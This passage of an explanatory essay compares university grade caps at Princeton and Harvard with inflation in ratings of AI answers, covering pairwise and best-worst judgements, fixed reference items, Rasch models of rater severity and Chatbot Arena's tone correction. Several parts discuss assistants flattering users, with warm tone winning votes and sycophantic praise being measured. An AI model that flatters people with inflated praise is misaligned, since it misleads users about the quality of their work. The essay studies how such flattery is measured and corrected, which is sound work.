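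Princeton's faculty dropped the targets in 2014, after a committee concluded that people misread them as quotas and that students felt they were competing for scarce As (Princeton University, *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy*, 2014). The committee found no measurable harm to students' chances of jobs, fellowships or graduate places. Departments then set their own standards. Two-thirds of course grades are now in the A range (Cipriano, *A’s Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*, 2026). The committee's chair, Clarence Rowley, told Cipriano that it may have been "overly optimistic" about leaving the matter to departments.

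Repeal doesn't seem to have ended the stress either. Professors told Cipriano that students appear more anxious about grades than ever, and one, Fred Hughson, suggested that a B feels more insulting when most grades are As. Some teachers have also started to restore distinctions at the top of the scale by giving the A+ to a fixed share of the class instead of saving it for rare work, according to Princeton University's grading report. Princeton had taken no new action by September 2026, according to The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026).

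Harvard's cap will be stricter than either. From autumn 2027, most courses may give As to 20% of students plus four more, or six in a class of ten and 34 in a class of 150. The faculty approved it 458 to 201, according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, and supporters expect it to cut As to about a third of all grades. In a student survey cited in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, 85% of respondents opposed it. Yale was considering its own cap in November 2026, as The College Fix reported in *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

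The rule does not limit A-minuses, so grades could bunch one step lower. In Harvard's philosophy courses, As rose from 30% of grades in 2015–16 to 66% last year (Rinard, 2026, *I Voted for the Cap on A's*). Suppose a course of 100 students gives 66 As and 34 A-minuses. Under the cap it may give only 24 As. If the other 76 students all get an A-minus, the most information a grade could carry falls from 0.92 bits to 0.80. If the teacher instead divides those 76 equally between A-minus and B+, that maximum rises to 1.56 bits. The cap will therefore help only if teachers spread students across the grades below A.

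Harvard will also rank students by their average percentile in their courses when it awards honours. The ranking could reveal differences that letter grades hide, but it will not appear on transcripts, so employers will not see it.

Arts departments face the largest adjustment. In the most recent academic year, 91% of undergraduates in theatre, dance and media courses got a flat A, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026). Peter Simpson, who teaches acting through movement, now grades weekly writing, attendance and punctuality. He worries about having to give his best performer a B while a less creative student meets every requirement. His grades may become more varied but less informative about acting. The conductor of the university's orchestra would accept pass/fail grading for all performance classes, which would remove nearly all the information from those grades.

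In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the newspaper's editorial board objects to the cap because applying the same standard to every course need not produce the same distribution of grades. Students in Harvard's hardest mathematics course are already exceptional, and under the cap many of them will get the same grade as good students in an ordinary course. A cap also hides real improvement, since a class that learns twice as much as last year's may get no more As.

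At all three colleges, grades started to fall before the rules took effect. Wellesley's fell during the debate in 2003, Princeton's fell in the year before its targets began, and Harvard's fell after the dean asked teachers to reconsider their standards. Attention to grading can evidently lower grades for a while on its own, so some of the drop that follows a rule may not be due to the rule.

### Correcting ratings of AI answers

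A cap would suit AI ratings badly. If annotators could give a 5 to only a fifth of answers, the share of 5s would stay the same however much the models improved. Developers have better options, but each deals with only some of the faults in a set of ratings:

| Method | Everyone's standards shift | Some raters are stricter | Marks bunch at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two answers | Cancels out | Cancels out | Helps, unless the answers are nearly equal |
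| Choose the best and worst of several | Cancels out | Cancels out | Helps, unless the answers are nearly equal |
| Repeat fixed items in every batch | Measures the shift | Measures it only if each rater marks them | Does not help |
| Estimate each rater's severity | Does not help without fixed items | Corrects for it | Does not help |

(The first two rows assume that one person judges all the answers in a set.)

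Comparisons are often easier to make than absolute ratings. Findeis and colleagues give the example of friendliness, where picking the friendlier of two answers is simpler than scoring hundreds of answers consistently.

Best-worst choices get more information from each judgement. In the usual version, a person sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which it was best minus the share in which it was worst. An answer that appears eight times and is best five times and worst once scores 0.5. Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to grade the strength of praise in sentences, and the two raters agreed fairly well (0.75 out of 1). Like the results of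 simple comparisons, best-worst scores are relative, so a good answer will score badly if it appears only among better ones.

Repeatedly rating the same answers can reveal a shift in standards. Suppose a developer mixes the same 50 old answers into every batch without identifying them. Over a year, their average rating rises from 3.4 to 3.7, while the average for new answers rises from 3.5 to 4.1. If standards moved equally for all answers, 0.3 points of the 0.6-point rise are inflation and the rest is improvement. The old answers should include plenty of middling ones, because an answer that already gets a 5 cannot go higher. The new answers in each batch should be similar in quality, or the contrast could lower the old answers' ratings, as it did in the speech tests.

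The nearest existing example comes from research on hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled by answering ten questions about each comment. Seventy of these were reference comments with more than 200 sets of answers each. The reference comments helped to build a common scale for all the raters, but they weren't used to track changes in the raters' standards over the years.

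Sachdeva and Boudol separated the raters' severity from the content of the comments with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. Applied to the quality of AI answers, it would be

log(chance of mark *k* / chance of mark *k* − 1) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the quality of the answer, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the question the rater is asked about the answer, *α* is the rater's severity, and *τ*ₖ is how hard it is to get from mark *k* − 1 to mark *k*. The logarithm is natural.

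Suppose, with invented values, that Ann is lenient (*α* = −1), Ben is strict (*α* = 1), *δ* is 0, and *τ* is 0.5 for the step from 4 to 5. Ann rates several similar answers from one assistant, and 73% of those she marks 4 or 5 get a 5. Ben does the same for a second assistant, and the share is 50%. The first assistant has the higher share of 5s, but the second is better after adjusting for the raters' severity. A share of 73% corresponds to a log ratio of 1, so the first assistant's quality is 1 + 0 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. A share of 50% corresponds to a log ratio of 0, so the second assistant's quality is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

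To estimate these severities, the developer needs Ann and Ben to mark some of the same answers, or to be linked through other raters. Otherwise Ann's high marks could mean that she is lenient or that she was given better answers. The same problem arises between years. Adding 1 to every *θ* and every *α* leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the developer cannot tell better answers from more lenient raters unless something connects the two years, as fixed items do. Sachdeva and Boudol placed AI raters on the human scale in a similar way, by holding the comments' scores at the values estimated from people's answers.

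Nine AI models also labeled the comments. A scale built only from their answers ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. But across a wider group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, which here means slower to call something hateful, with a correlation of 0.52. A company that upgrades its AI judge could therefore see its average scores change even if the texts stay the same.

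A single severity value can also be too simple, because the models' strictness varied with the question and with the group that a comment targeted. And no severity model can recover differences between answers if every rater gives nearly all of them a 5.

Chatbot Arena's control for sentiment addresses a separate problem, which is that a warm tone can win votes. In a simplified form, this kind of correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

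probability that voters prefer A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *γ*(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

where *s* measures how positive an answer's tone is and *γ* is the effect of tone on votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one is warmer by one unit and *γ* is 0.2. The warmer model wins about 55% of the votes. Without the extra term it would get a higher score, and with it the scores are equal.

The correction relies on a correlation, and Findeis and colleagues stress that their own measurements of what voters reward do too. If warm answers also tend to be more helpful in ways that the statistical model leaves out, the correction will take away credit they deserve. It also treats deserved and undeserved warmth alike. And because it changes only the ranking, users would still receive the same flattering answers.

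### Making an assistant's verdict easier to read

A user who asks an assistant to judge a single essay has no batch of ratings to correct, so the verdict itself has to include more information. An assistant could state its criteria, for example that an "excellent" essay must answer the main objection to its thesis. The user could then check whether the essay does so.

Researchers have tested explicit criteria for judging praise, but not whether such criteria help users interpret it. SyPr, the measure from Vennemeyer and colleagues, beat both GPT-5.4's overall judgment and an existing measure of social sycophancy. SyPr scored 91.9% on a test where the existing measure scored 76.3%. But the team fitted SyPr to human labels, so the criteria alone may not explain its advantage. Criteria can also shift attention to whatever is easiest to check, as Simpson fears will happen in his acting class.

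An assistant could also rank the essay against marked examples, such as "better than 12 of these 20 essays that examiners have marked". This would give "good" a fixed meaning and let the user read the essays ranked just above and below theirs. In the closest trial, by Garg and Johari, ratings became more informative when clients compared a freelancer with others they had hired. However, those clients knew the people they were comparing, and no known trial has tested such rankings with users of assistants. The ranking's accuracy would also depend on how well the assistant can tell better essays from worse ones, which varied widely in the marking studies.

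A third possibility is to publish how often an assistant gives each verdict. Butcher and colleagues note that Cornell has done something similar for grades, making the median grade in each course public from 1996. Employers can use the medians to interpret an A, but students can also use them to see which courses grade generously.

Users would need to know how often an assistant praises good work and how often it praises weak work, not just how often it gives praise overall. Suppose it calls 80 of 100 good essays excellent, and 60 of 100 weak ones. A user who knew only the overall rate, 70%, would have reason to discount the praise, but couldn't calculate by how much. With both rates, the user could calculate that an essay it calls excellent has a 57% chance of being good, if good and weak essays are equally common. No known trial has given users such a record and measured whether they judged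 their own work more accurately.
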